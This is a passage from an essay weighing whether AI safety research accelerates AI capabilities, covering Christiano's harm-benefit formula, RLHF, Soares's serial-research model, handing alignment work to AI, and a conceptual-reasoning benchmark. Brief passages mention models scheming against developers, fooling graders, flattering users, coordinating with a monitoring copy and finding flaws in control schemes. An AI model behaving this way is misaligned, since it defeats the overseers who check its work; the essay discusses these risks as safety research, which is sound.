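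The speed-up would be less than 10 per cent because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. In his 2023 argument with Hendrycks, Christiano guessed that 10 per cent more people would add only about 3 per cent. If progress grows as a power of the number of researchers $N$, his guess implies

$$\text{speed} \propto N^{0.31},$$

since $1.1^{0.31}$ is about 1.03. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress only about 24 per cent faster.

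Greenblatt's two percentages aren't directly comparable. A small speed-up in capabilities could do more harm than a large loss of safety progress if a month of capabilities progress matters much more than a month of safety research. But safety researchers aren't trying to advance capabilities, so they presumably advance them much less than they would if they switched jobs. To compare the percentages, we need to estimate the relative importance of a month of each kind of progress, and how much less safety researchers advance capabilities than they would after switching.

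### Three quantities

Christiano had suggested a way to combine them in 2023, in reply to Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety. He used three quantities:

- $A$ is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
- $B$ is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly.
- $C$ is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month.

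Consider a month's work by the whole field. If the safety researchers had spent it on capabilities, they would have contributed roughly $A$ months of capabilities progress. They worked on safety instead, so they contributed $AB$ months. In the same month they moved safety research forward by one month. Multiplying the capabilities progress by $C$ puts the harm in the same units as the benefit, so

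$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit}} = A \times B \times C.$$

Christiano put $B$ at 10 per cent, $C$ at 10, and $A$ at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one defines safety work. The harm is then 1 to 10 per cent of the benefit. At the upper end, a month of safety research brings capabilities forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. With $C$ at 10, this cancels three days of the month's safety progress.

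$C$ is the least intuitive of the three. If powerful AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of safety research and a month of all other useful preparation, such as writing laws. A $C$ of 10 means that safety research makes up about a tenth of all this preparation. Christiano thought that $C$ had been much lower in the past, because there was little preparation besides safety research, and that it would rise as the world reacted to AI. It has probably risen since he wrote, because several governments now have institutes for testing models.

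Christiano thought most corrections to the formula would make the harm look smaller. For example, the formula treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. He put its share of that progress below 30 per cent, because better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people also matter. This reduces the range to at most 0.3 to 3 per cent, and his own estimate was about 1 per cent.

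He also thought that avoiding risky topics would do more harm than good. If safety researchers gave up 30 per cent of their possible topics, they would crowd into the remaining ones, where each extra person achieves less. Even a simple 30 per cent loss of safety progress would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a harm worth 1 to 10 per cent. But avoiding some topics could be worthwhile if a few projects cause most of the harm. For example, it would be worth giving up 2 per cent of safety progress to avoid half of a 10 per cent harm.

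The formula also applies to MATS's estimate that one safety researcher makes up for the harm done by 5 to 10 capabilities researchers. If there are ten times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, one more person is proportionally a ten times larger addition to safety than to capabilities. That comparison leaves out $C$, and dividing by a $C$ of 10 reduces the advantage from a factor of ten to a factor of one. Christiano's correction for chips and other causes raises it to about three. On these numbers, a programme that sends eight people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities still does more good than harm, but by a smaller margin than MATS's figures suggest.

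### How many safety researchers are there?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time technical staff at 67 active organisations, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. It also counts about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, who don't belong in $A$. The 600 technical staff would be 10 per cent of all AI researchers if there are 6,000 in the world, or 1 per cent if there are 60,000. Which total is closer depends on whether one counts only people who develop new methods or everyone who does research with machine learning.

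The figure of 600 is rough. The person who made the count looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then guessed. The count includes 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years were much higher than in the 2022 version, and asked whether the new total might also be too low by 50 to 100 per cent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. The estimates for past years rose partly because the new version assumes each organisation has always been its present size.

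Of the conference papers accepted in 2026, 8.3 per cent were about AI safety, which gives another estimate of $A$. This estimate is near the top of Christiano's range, but it is probably too high because AI companies publish little of their best capabilities research.

The two sources also conflict on whether $A$ is rising. Technical safety staff grew by about 21 per cent a year, and a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed to data suggesting that capabilities staff grew by 30 to 40 per cent. If so, $A$ is falling, yet safety's share of papers has risen steeply. Both trends could be real if many safety papers come from university researchers outside safety organisations, while companies hire capabilities researchers who publish nothing.

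### Where the sign changes

The table shows the harm as a percentage of the benefit, with $C$ at 10. A figure above 100 per cent means that safety research does more harm than good. The totals of 60,000, 10,000 and 3,000 researchers are only examples.

| $A$ | Basis | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 1$ | $B = 10$ | $B$ at which harm equals benefit |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 600 of 60,000 researchers | 1% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
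| 6% | 600 of 10,000 researchers | 6% | 60% | 600% | 1.7 |
| 8.3% | Share of 2026 conference papers | 8.3% | 83% | 830% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 600 of 3,000 researchers | 20% | 200% | 2,000% | 0.5 |

If Christiano is right about $B$, the gain in safety is much larger than the harm from the speed-up in every row. If $B$ is 1, which is larger depends on $A$. If $B$ is 10, the gain at best equals the harm.

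Christiano considered $B$ the most interesting point of disagreement. He had the impression that many people in the safety community put it at about 1, and at about 10 for good alignment work. He said that a $B$ of 1 would make these side effects worth thinking about, and a $B$ of 10 would make them a major consideration in choosing projects. With $A$ at 8.3 per cent, "a major consideration" seems too mild, because a $B$ of 10 would make the harm eight times as large as the benefit, and the typical project would be a mistake.

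$C$ gets less attention but could matter as much. Christiano asked whether the world was making 2, 10 or 100 other kinds of preparation as important as safety research. If the answer is 100, then even with his $B$ of 0.1 and an $A$ of 8.3 per cent, the harm is 83 per cent of the benefit. Someone could therefore agree with him about how little safety researchers speed up AI and still think their work does only slightly more good than harm, but only if they also think safety research is about a hundredth of the world's useful preparation.

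The formula also takes it for granted that safety research makes AI safer. If only a fraction $D$ of the apparent progress is real, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{A \times B \times C}{D}.$$

If the first three multiply to 8.3 per cent and $D$ is 5 per cent, the harm is about 1.7 times the benefit. Christiano thought that people who call safety research harmful usually believe something like this. He replied that their real objection is then that the research doesn't help, which would be reason enough not to do it even without side effects. This is true, but it also means that catubc's claims about easy problems and about speed aren't independent, because the less the research achieves, the smaller the side effect needed to make it harmful.

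### How much do safety researchers speed up capabilities?

If $B$ were 1, a person who studies how to detect lies would advance capabilities as much as someone who works on capabilities all day. That is hard to believe of a typical safety researcher. But $B$ is an average, and a few people could account for most of it. If 99 researchers out of 100 have a $B$ of 0.05 and the last has a $B$ of 20, the average is about 0.25, five times what it would be without that one person. A random sample of projects would probably miss that person's work.

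Some people think that the safety community has more than its share of such researchers. One participant in the 2023 argument thought that people worried about AI were unusually good at picturing AGI and at looking for designs more interesting than a bigger network. Another commenter argued that if the safety community is right about AI, it must have understood something that most of the field missed, which would let its members contribute out of proportion to their numbers. Christiano thought bigger models mattered more than clever ideas, and he regarded RLHF as a typical example of an approach that isn't clever.

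RLHF is the most likely outlier, so the estimates of its speed-up offer a check on all this. They are at least four to eight weeks on Habryka's figures and a few days for Christiano's own work. Suppose that safety researchers made up 1 per cent of the field from 2017 to 2022. On the formula's assumptions, they would have brought AI forward by about 22 days if they had all worked on capabilities instead. Dividing Habryka's figures by 22 days gives a $B$ of about 1.3 to 2.6 from RLHF alone. If Christiano's few days were three, the same division gives about 0.14. The dispute over RLHF therefore accounts for much of the dispute over $B$.

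These figures also let us compare the harm with the benefit without knowing $A$ or $B$. With $C$ at 10, a speed-up of four to eight weeks does as much harm as losing 280 to 560 days of safety progress. The field had about 2,190 days of progress in those six years, so the harm is 13 to 26 per cent of the benefit. On Habryka's minimum figures, therefore, RLHF didn't cancel out the field's work, unless most of that work was useless or the true speed-up was several times larger.

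Another objection, about $A$, is that most machine-learning researchers don't work on frontier models. Many build tools for hospitals, say, or study small networks. If only 3,000 people advance the frontier, 600 safety researchers equal 20 per cent of that number, and the harm at least doubles.

But most safety researchers don't work on frontier models either. Of the 604 people in the 2025 count, only 85 were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They would be less than 3 per cent of the 3,000. The other 519 could still influence frontier models through their publications, but so could the machine-learning researchers whom the objection leaves out. It makes more sense to do separate calculations for safety researchers inside and outside the companies. $B$ is probably higher inside, because researchers there work on the models that get released, and probably lower outside, as Kwa argued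 about the trainees in MATS.

Nate Showell, another reader of catubc's post, argued in favour of safety research that it adds no scale. Much of the progress in AI has come from training larger models on more data with more chips, and a paper on interpretability supplies none of these. A commenter under *a note about differential technological development* similarly thought that almost nothing except scaling affects how soon AI becomes smarter than people, but then named work on making AI pursue goals as a second exception.

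Showell's point is a good reason to expect a low $B$ for research that never reaches a product. It is weaker for research that does, because revenue from a popular product pays for more chips. Reasoning models weaken it further, because much of their improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

### Do small accelerations grow?

Conjecture argued that even a slight acceleration is dangerous, for two reasons. Small contributions to capabilities add up if every alignment researcher ignores their own. Progress also compounds, so a small gain today becomes a large one later.

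Christiano's formula already covers the adding up, since $A$ includes every safety researcher. The claim about compounding depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose that capabilities grow exponentially, as $K(t) = K_0e^{kt}$, and that a discovery suddenly multiplies them by $1+\varepsilon$. They then reach any later level sooner by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{k}.$$

In this equation, the time saved doesn't depend on when the discovery is made. If capabilities double every seven months, a 1 per cent gain saves about three days, whether it comes ten years before AGI or one year before.

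A DeepMind alignment researcher made this objection in the comments, and pointed out that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration and gave an example in dollars. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment that grows by 20 per cent a year, the sum will be far more than $2 billion after ten years. It would be about $12.4 billion, but if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money is still the same percentage of the total.

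Early gains do matter more if growth is faster than exponential, a possibility that another commenter raised. Suppose that capabilities follow

$$K(t) = \frac{1}{T-t},$$

so that they shoot up as the date $T$ approaches. A gain of 1 per cent then brings $T$ forward by about 1 per cent of the time remaining. That is about five weeks if there are ten years left, but less than four days if there is one year left. Growth might take this shape for a while if AI systems increasingly improve their successors. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier makes this more plausible, but it covers only one company over a short period.

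Christiano's overhang argument supports the opposite conclusion. As an illustration, he supposed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. The half-year regained later would make up for the year lost now if time later is worth twice as much as time now.

He guessed that faster progress had stopped being good for the world around the time of GPT-3 and was probably harmful by 2023, though less harmful than people who ignored this effect would think. If he is right, $C$ should be lower for work that speeds up AI in the short term. But the halving and the doubling are both illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how much lower.

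### Research that can't be hurried

All the calculations so far treat a month of safety progress as equal, no matter who produces it. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is the mistake. In *a note about differential technological development*, he argues against people who say their research advances capabilities but advances alignment more.

He gives a simplified model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take one person five years each and that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If $n$ people work on the five-year pieces and four others start on the 25-year pieces immediately, the whole job takes roughly

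$$\max\left(25, \frac{900}{n}\right)\ \text{years}.$$

With 36 people on the short pieces, both parts finish after 25 years, and adding more people wouldn't shorten that time.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. A project finishes all 900 person-years of the short pieces at once, but also brings AGI forward by two years. AGI now arrives a year before alignment can be finished, because the project has done 90 per cent of the work in person-years but the remaining 10 per cent still takes 25 years.

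Small accelerations matter in this model even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 15 and 35 years from now, the chance that alignment is ready in time is 50 per cent. Bringing AGI forward by one month reduces that chance by about 0.4 percentage points, and bringing it forward by two years reduces it to 40 per cent. Once enough people are working on the short pieces, more work on them doesn't raise the chance, so in Christiano's terms $C$ is infinite for that extra work. For the long pieces $C$ is 1, because finishing them a month sooner exactly offsets AGI arriving a month sooner.

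Soares expected research to be easier to divide among many people the closer it is to observing how current systems behave. He thought theoretical work was slower because researchers might have to find better concepts first. His examples were general relativity and fields of mathematics where a new generation had to grow up with flawed ideas before somebody could replace those ideas. He therefore felt more positive about theoretical work on alignment, even where it might advance capabilities. He didn't want alignment research to stop, and called it humanity's biggest hope.

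Christiano disputed Soares's claim that alignment research has to be done in sequence while capabilities research can be done in parallel, and complained that Soares gave no real evidence or argument for it. That is a little harsh, since the history of science is some evidence that new concepts take time. But this supports only the half of the claim about alignment, and Soares says much less about why capabilities research should be free of the same delays.

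A commenter under *a note about differential technological development* asked what a similar model of building AGI would look like. Suppose that AGI also needs 26 years of work that can't be hurried, and a lot of work that can. A safety project that speeds up the second kind doesn't bring AGI forward, because the first kind still takes 26 years. The project would do harm only if it shortened the slow part. The commenter guessed that Soares would say the slow part is small because AGI needs few new insights. The years since then seem to fit that guess fairly well, as companies have made great progress by enlarging the same basic kind of network and training it more. But chip factories and power stations also take years to build, and safety research can do little to hurry them except by attracting money.

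Others doubted that alignment is so slow. One reader noted that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up when more people join, as in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Anthropic's work on blackmail looks more like engineering, since its researchers could try several kinds of training side by side and compare the results. It would be evidence against Soares's view only if those methods also worked on much more capable systems.

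In the model, a small acceleration is also decisive only if the deadline is close to 25 years away. If AGI is ten years away, an extra month won't be enough to finish the long pieces. Soares did not expect to have decades before AGI, but he thought that most futures that go well are ones in which people have more time, so those are the ones worth protecting.

The figure of 25 years also depends on people doing the thinking. Another commenter wanted, as Garriga-Alonso did, to use aligned AI to help align its successors. An AI system that could do good theoretical research might do the equivalent of 25 years of human thinking in far less time. Whether it could be trusted with that work would then matter much more than an acceleration of a few weeks.

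## Should models be made better at safety research?

Soares's slow pieces of research take 25 years because people have to do the thinking. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest that AI systems about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, a 25-year piece of research would take ten months.

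Today's models aren't good enough at some of the skills alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning and strategic judgement. Some safety researchers are trying to improve these skills so that AI can do much of the research before it becomes too dangerous to use. They are advancing these capabilities on purpose, whereas RLHF may have sped up AI as a side effect. In 2026, people on LessWrong argued about whether anyone can improve these skills without also improving other capabilities.

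### Handing the work over

Greenblatt and Stastny expect that people will increasingly have to defer to AI. At the extreme, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside threats and choosing a strategy. They think a rushed handover would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better. If nobody can buy time, they would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme against their developers, easier to supervise and less able to take over.

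That minimum depends on a model's weakest relevant skill. The model has to do machine-learning research, work through confusing conceptual problems, foresee safety problems and make good decisions with little feedback. Suppose that models become hard to control at a general ability of 90 on an imaginary scale, but their philosophical reasoning is good enough for safety research only at 100. Developers would then have to build a model that is hard to control to get a competent safety researcher. If better training in philosophy lowered the required ability from 100 to 80, they could hand over the research before models became hard to control.

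Even imperfect first systems could make their successors wiser and better aligned, as long as they were good enough to start with. Greenblatt and Stastny call this a "basin of good deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but they don't know how hard it is to reach. Given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month over rivals, they tentatively put the chance that AI would manage the risks above 90 per cent.

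The lead matters because safety work uses resources that a careless rival would spend on capabilities. Greenblatt and Stastny describe this as a tax, which one can write (in symbols that are not theirs) as $\tau$, the effort spent on keeping AI safe to defer to, divided by the effort spent on capabilities. If a rival with the same resources needs $T$ months to reach some dangerous level of ability, the careful project needs $T(1+\tau)$ months, so

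$$\text{lead needed} = \tau T.$$

If $T$ is three months and the tax is one third, a one-month lead is enough. If safety instead takes ten times as much effort as capabilities, the project needs a lead of two and a half years. AI that is better at conceptual work would presumably lower the tax. It might also give the project more time, for instance by negotiating with rivals.

In a hypothetical case from an analysis on LessWrong, a company has a three-month lead and needs safety work that would take people 25 to 125 years, or 100 to 500 times as long. An AI system that runs 30 times as fast as a person could do seven and a half years of thinking in those three months. Many copies working at once would have to do the rest, so Soares's question of how much of the work can be divided applies here too.

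Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, proposes a different use for better reasoning. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Dai suggests that AI with good strategic judgement might realise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and help people arrange a worldwide pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but worries that this is too hard. Strategy has a clearer target, and models already learn simpler kinds of it.

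Dai prefers this to having models refuse capabilities work on their own initiative, because a company would treat refusal as a fault and train it away. The proposal assumes that models near human level are aligned. If they aren't, being better at strategy could help them take over. One commenter also doubted that a lack of judgement is the problem, since many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't get the world to coordinate.

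### How good are models at conceptual reasoning?

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) calls a question "conceptual" if people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments, as with most questions about ethics or consciousness. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because an experiment can help to settle it. Experiments can also help with much alignment research, since researchers can train a model and see what happens. But nobody can yet run the experiment that would show whether a plan for aligning AI far smarter than people will work.

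Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), from Redwood Research and Anthropic, measure this ability in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The largest part of their index tests whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Experts rated the arguments, and models have to rate them too. Epoch AI gives the score as the correlation between the two sets of ratings, multiplied by 100:

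$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}},$$

where $m_i$ is the model's rating of argument $i$, $h_i$ is the experts' average rating, and the bars mark averages over all arguments. A model that is equally too generous to every argument loses nothing.

The second part tests consistency. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it gives a 30 per cent chance that a claim is true but a 40 per cent chance that this claim and another are both true. The third part has 407 questions about decision theory, many about situations in which a model deals with near copies of itself.

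The arguments count for 60 per cent of the index and the other two parts for 20 per cent each. Because experts disagree, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 on the arguments. The practical ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91.$$

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the decision theory questions correctly, so that part has little room for improvement.

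These high scores don't show that models can do conceptual safety research. The index tests whether a model recognises a good argument, which is easier than thinking of one. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so the scores also depend heavily on one person's judgement, although the raters agreed well on the arguments that several of them scored.

Evidence from agents at work is less favourable. Cooper and colleagues cite METR's finding from early 2026 that agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts. They also quote METR on reports that agents were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to check and they can try many approaches. So AI seems to help most with the parts of safety research that resemble ordinary engineering.

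Cooper and colleagues want AI to be able to do safety research early relative to the abilities that make it dangerous. Conceptual reasoning is improving anyway, which could be a reason to leave the problem to the companies, but we can't tell from the steady rise in scores whether the ability will arrive early enough.

There is some evidence that conceptual reasoning is not just general ability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on this index. This is far from showing that someone can train one ability without changing the other.

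### The case against

The critic who set off the LessWrong dispute doubts that anyone can make models better at safety research without also making them better at capabilities research. Models are bad at messy reasoning and unreliable when answers can't be checked, and these weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. A company choosing which of a hundred ideas to test in an expensive training run needs much the same judgement as someone choosing between alignment plans.

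*Anti-Slop Interventions?* had described the same overlap more favourably. It starts from John Wentworth's argument that catastrophe is most likely to come from "slop", meaning AI work that looks good but isn't, rather than from scheming. If so, people working on capabilities and on alignment both want AI to stop producing slop. This should make it easier to get the companies' help, but it also means that a remedy might speed up AI.

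The critic accepts that philosophy is narrower than messy reasoning in general and probably helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. But a method for improving philosophy might also work in other areas. The critic's example is the phrase "let's think step by step", which made language models better at reasoning when people added it to a prompt. It seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers, but the critic thinks it led to reasoning models.

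The phrase shows how much a simple trick can matter, but it is a poor example of a technique spreading beyond a narrow field. The researchers who introduced it in 2022 tested it on arithmetic and logic from the start. A better example would be a method developed for ethics that turned out to improve programming.

The critic also worries about work that AI can't speed up. If AI arrives sooner, there is less time to campaign for a pause, raise money for a new alignment idea or develop ways of verifying how countries use their chips. Another participant replied that better AI researchers would compensate by doing more safety work in total. The critic agreed that they could make up for much of the lost time, but doubted that having a better model six months earlier would help anyone get a bill through Congress.

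Dai's hope for a pause faces a related problem. The critic expects AI companies to have the best models and the most computing power, so if AI becomes good at lobbying, the companies will probably out-lobby the people who want a pause. A member of the team behind the conceptual benchmarks replied that people could instead train AI to assess whether a pause is needed, which should help whichever side is right. This distinction is sensible, but being right does not guarantee winning a vote.

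### Can the work be both effective and harmless?

People who want to improve conceptual reasoning often call it neglected and fairly easy to improve. The critic complains that when asked about side effects, they say outsiders can hardly speed up AI because companies have already spent billions and found the easy improvements. The critic thinks it is hard to believe both claims and also accept that the two kinds of ability overlap.

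The team member saw no contradiction, and drew a comparison with debating ethics in Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu but couldn't do much to improve their debates in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people work on general abilities and 20 on philosophical reasoning, and that progress in each field is proportional to the number of people. Ten more people then start working on philosophical reasoning, and a fifth of what they achieve carries over to general abilities. Philosophical reasoning advances 50 per cent faster. General abilities gain the equivalent of two people and advance 0.02 per cent faster, which puts them less than two hours further ahead after a year.

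According to this redundancy argument, an outsider's contribution is mostly wasted where companies already push hard. That is a good reason to work on something else, but it also means the contribution does little harm. The team member thinks redundancy is a much stronger argument than acceleration against automating the parts of alignment research that resemble ordinary AI research. On this view, people should look for skills that companies neglect. Oesterheld's project description for MATS has the same aim, and adds that companies' usual training may even make some of these skills worse, for example by teaching models to flatter.

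So the three beliefs can all be true. But the calculation assumes that progress comes in small pieces in proportion to effort, and "let's think step by step" didn't come that way. The team member answers that such cases are unusual. Capabilities researchers had often said that a philosophy dataset would be too far from what models are used for to help much. The team member treated longer reasoning and training models to follow instructions as exceptions, but these are two of the most important advances of the past few years, so it would be unwise to ignore them.

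What the researchers produce matters. A recording of philosophers arguing, or a set of rated arguments, is mainly useful for philosophy, while a new way of training models on questions without checkable answers could be useful for almost anything. The team member doesn't think inventing general techniques is the best use of the team's time, partly because somebody else would probably find them.

### Why philosophy might stay separate

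The team member also expects little spillover because of how companies train models to reason. A program can check answers in mathematics, so a developer can let a model attempt a problem an enormous number of times and reward the one attempt that works, however unusual the idea. Nobody can do this with an essay on consciousness, because a brilliant new argument and a confused one may both look strange. Picking a winner from a billion essays would mostly reward noise or teach the model to fool the judge.

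Philosophy therefore has to rely on weaker signals, such as ratings by people or by other models. Methods for improving those signals help mathematics less, because it already has a better one. The team member also argued that questions about what we ought to value can be separate from predictions about the world, so a model could get better at answering those questions without getting better at AI research.

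This argument works well for ethics and decision theory. It is less convincing for research judgement, because a company can't easily check whether a new research direction will prove useful in two years. The critic worried most about this kind of general conceptual ability, which might help models invent new architectures. Companies also have a commercial reason to want it, since ordinary science needs conceptual work too, so outsiders who help improve it do less harm but are also less needed.

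Redundancy doesn't protect against dangerous skills that companies aren't trying to improve. The team member raised this problem, which the critic had left out, and considered it much more serious than a general speed-up. One example was finding flaws in the schemes developers use to control untrusted AI. Few people are trying to make models better at this, so a small team could have a large effect.

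Decision theory may be another case of this. A model that reasons well about what its copies will do might avoid pointless conflicts with them, but it might also coordinate more easily with a copy that is supposed to monitor it. *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, a personal blog post, proposes measuring whether gains in a quality such as consistent probabilities come with gains in deception. This seems like a better way to choose which skills to train than guessing from their names.

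### Skill or trust?

The critic expects alignment research by AI to be limited more by a lack of trust than by a lack of skill, because even a brilliant AI philosopher is of little use if nobody can rely on its conclusions. On this view, skill will probably come with more capable models anyway, but models still flatter users and depart from the behaviour their developers intend. Working on alignment directly would then do at least as much good as making models better at safety research, with fewer side effects.

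The team member replied that current models are aligned enough for more skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5 helps far more with empirical alignment research than Opus 4.1 did. The team member added that many remedies for misalignment, such as making automated graders harder to fool, look much like ordinary capabilities work.

The comparison between the two Claude models is good evidence about empirical research, where people can run the code and check the result. It is weaker evidence about conceptual research, where a person may be unable to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Being able to trust the AI therefore matters most for the work that this proposal would have AI do. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set aside the hardest part of the problem by assuming that somebody has separately made sure the AI isn't scheming.

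Skill and trust aren't completely separate, though. If a model praises a bad alignment plan because its user wrote it, the advice is useless whether the model missed the flaw or chose not to mention it. Training that rewards accurate criticism might help with both. But o3's honesty came to depend on what it had learned about its grader, and a model trained on expert ratings could similarly learn what the experts like to hear.

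The critic called the work a bad bet when other projects look as promising and less risky, but didn't claim to know that it does more harm than good. One alternative the critic suggested was to work on models' awareness that they are being tested, which makes tests of their behaviour hard to interpret. The team member replied that nearly every alignment project has side effects, so anyone proposing an alternative needs to compare the benefits as well.

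The critic also wanted people who do such research to invite criticism and decide in advance how to handle dangerous findings. Redwood shares its main dataset only on request, which limits who can train on it. But it built the benchmarks with Anthropic, one of the companies best placed to turn a general technique into a stronger model.

Experiments could test part of this dispute. Researchers could train copies of a model on conceptual arguments and compare them with copies without that training on AI research, deception and finding flaws in control schemes. The critic promised to reconsider if someone showed that a narrow ability had been improved without revealing a method that works for other abilities.

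## Can the three claims be true together, and would stopping help?

Whether catubc's three claims can all be true depends mostly on whether and when AI companies would have done the outside research themselves. If a company was about to do the same work, getting it for free saves money but can't make its models much stronger than they were going to be. Research the company would never have done may make its models stronger, but it saves no money, because the company wouldn't have paid for that work.

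### One technique, three cases

Suppose a charity spends $10 million developing a technique that makes AI agents more reliable, and a company adopts it. The company's agents cause fewer accidents, and its models are a month ahead of where they would be without the technique. The charity's effect depends on when the company would have developed the technique with its own money.

| When the company would have done the work | Money saved | Capabilities hastened | Safety gained |
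|---|---:|---|---|
| At the same time | $10 million | None | None |
| Six months later | $9.5 million | Models are a month ahead for six months | Fewer accidents for six months |
| Never | $0 | Models stay a month ahead | Fewer accidents for as long as the technique works |

The saving falls as the delay grows, because a distant cost matters less to the company than an immediate one. If its money earns a return of $r$ a year and it would have spent $C$ after $T$ years, the saving is worth

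$$\frac{C}{(1+r)^T}$$

today. At 10 per cent a year, a delay of six months reduces $10 million to $9.5 million, and a delay of 20 years reduces it to $1.5 million. The speed-up and the gain in safety both last longer as $T$ grows. So the saving is largest where the speed-up is smallest.

The company could spend the saved money on capabilities, but $10 million is tiny next to a leading AI company's revenue. More importantly, free research can be worth more than the money it saves. If the company would never have done the research because it didn't think the result was worth $10 million, the result is probably worth less than that. But if nobody at the company would have had the idea, it could be worth billions. RLHF might be an example, if Habryka is right that companies wouldn't have found it for years. The claims about free work and speed therefore conflict if "free" refers to savings on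 research budgets, as catubc's guess in dollars suggests, but not if it refers to the value of what companies receive.

The claim about easy problems fits the claim about free work. If a problem is easy in the sense that customers want a solution, a company will probably solve it soon anyway, so outside research saves the company money but does little to speed up AI. At worst, the research wastes the charity's money, which is a reason to fund something else but doesn't make the research dangerous.

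### A mixed set of projects

Real safety research consists of many projects, and the three claims can all be true of the whole even if they aren't true of any single project. Suppose that donors fund 100 projects at $1 million each:

- 60 fix failures that annoy customers and that companies would have fixed within weeks.
- 35 deal with dangers that no company was going to work on, and have no effect on capabilities.
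- 5 produce techniques that companies wouldn't have found for years, and each brings powerful AI forward by a week.

All three of catubc's claims would be true if most of this research solved easy problems, companies saved about $60 million, and powerful AI arrived five weeks sooner.

Stopping all 100 projects would avoid the five weeks of acceleration but also end the 35 projects on neglected dangers. Stopping only the 60 would leave the speed of AI almost unchanged and free $60 million for better projects. The last five projects cause all of the acceleration, so a funder who could recognise them in advance could avoid it by giving up only those five. Even if all three claims are true, they support stopping everything only if the 35 projects achieve very little or nobody can tell the groups apart.

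### Inevitable or harmful?

A reader argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF was either inevitable, and so pointless, or harmful. That dilemma leaves out the middle case in the table. Christiano replied that by the same reasoning, training ever larger language models has no effect on when AGI arrives, because somebody would have done that anyway too. He thought most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. He added that the harm has to be compared with the benefits, since most things, including LessWrong itself, have some bad effects.

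A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that a technique does $b$ units of good and $h$ units of harm for every month that it is available early, and that safety researchers bring it forward by $T$ months. The net effect is

$$(b-h)T.$$

A smaller $T$ makes the effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. If RLHF did harm, the fact that it was coming anyway reduces that harm but doesn't turn it into a benefit.

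The good and the harm needn't start at the same time, though. A company might have used human feedback to please its customers within a year, but taken five years to study how models trained this way mislead their overseers. If safety researchers bring the commercial use forward by $T_h$ months and the safety use forward by $T_b$ months, the net effect is

$$bT_b - hT_h.$$

If $b$ and $h$ are equal, bringing the safety use forward by 60 months and the commercial use by 12 does five times as much good as harm. Christiano's defence of RLHF fits this pattern, because he thought early work gave safety researchers a head start without giving companies much of one. But if companies adopt a technique and nobody follows up on the safety questions, $T_b$ is close to zero and the harm remains.

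### Techniques that companies want to use

A safeguard helps only if developers use it, and they will most readily use whatever improves their products. Research that makes models more useful will therefore spread widely, but it may also speed AI up. If research makes models slower or less helpful, it is unlikely to speed AI up, but perhaps only the more cautious companies will use it.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues for the first kind. In its view, the ideal technique would remove the existential risk from AI and improve models so much that nobody could compete without it. The post doesn't claim that anyone has found such a technique, and it still calls pushing capabilities forward in the meantime unwise. It gives RLHF as an early, imperfect example, since even companies with little interest in catastrophic risks use it. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic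 paper, which found that alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable.

The post reports a survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 per cent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research if it has some probability of advancing capabilities. About 65 per cent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to advancing capabilities.

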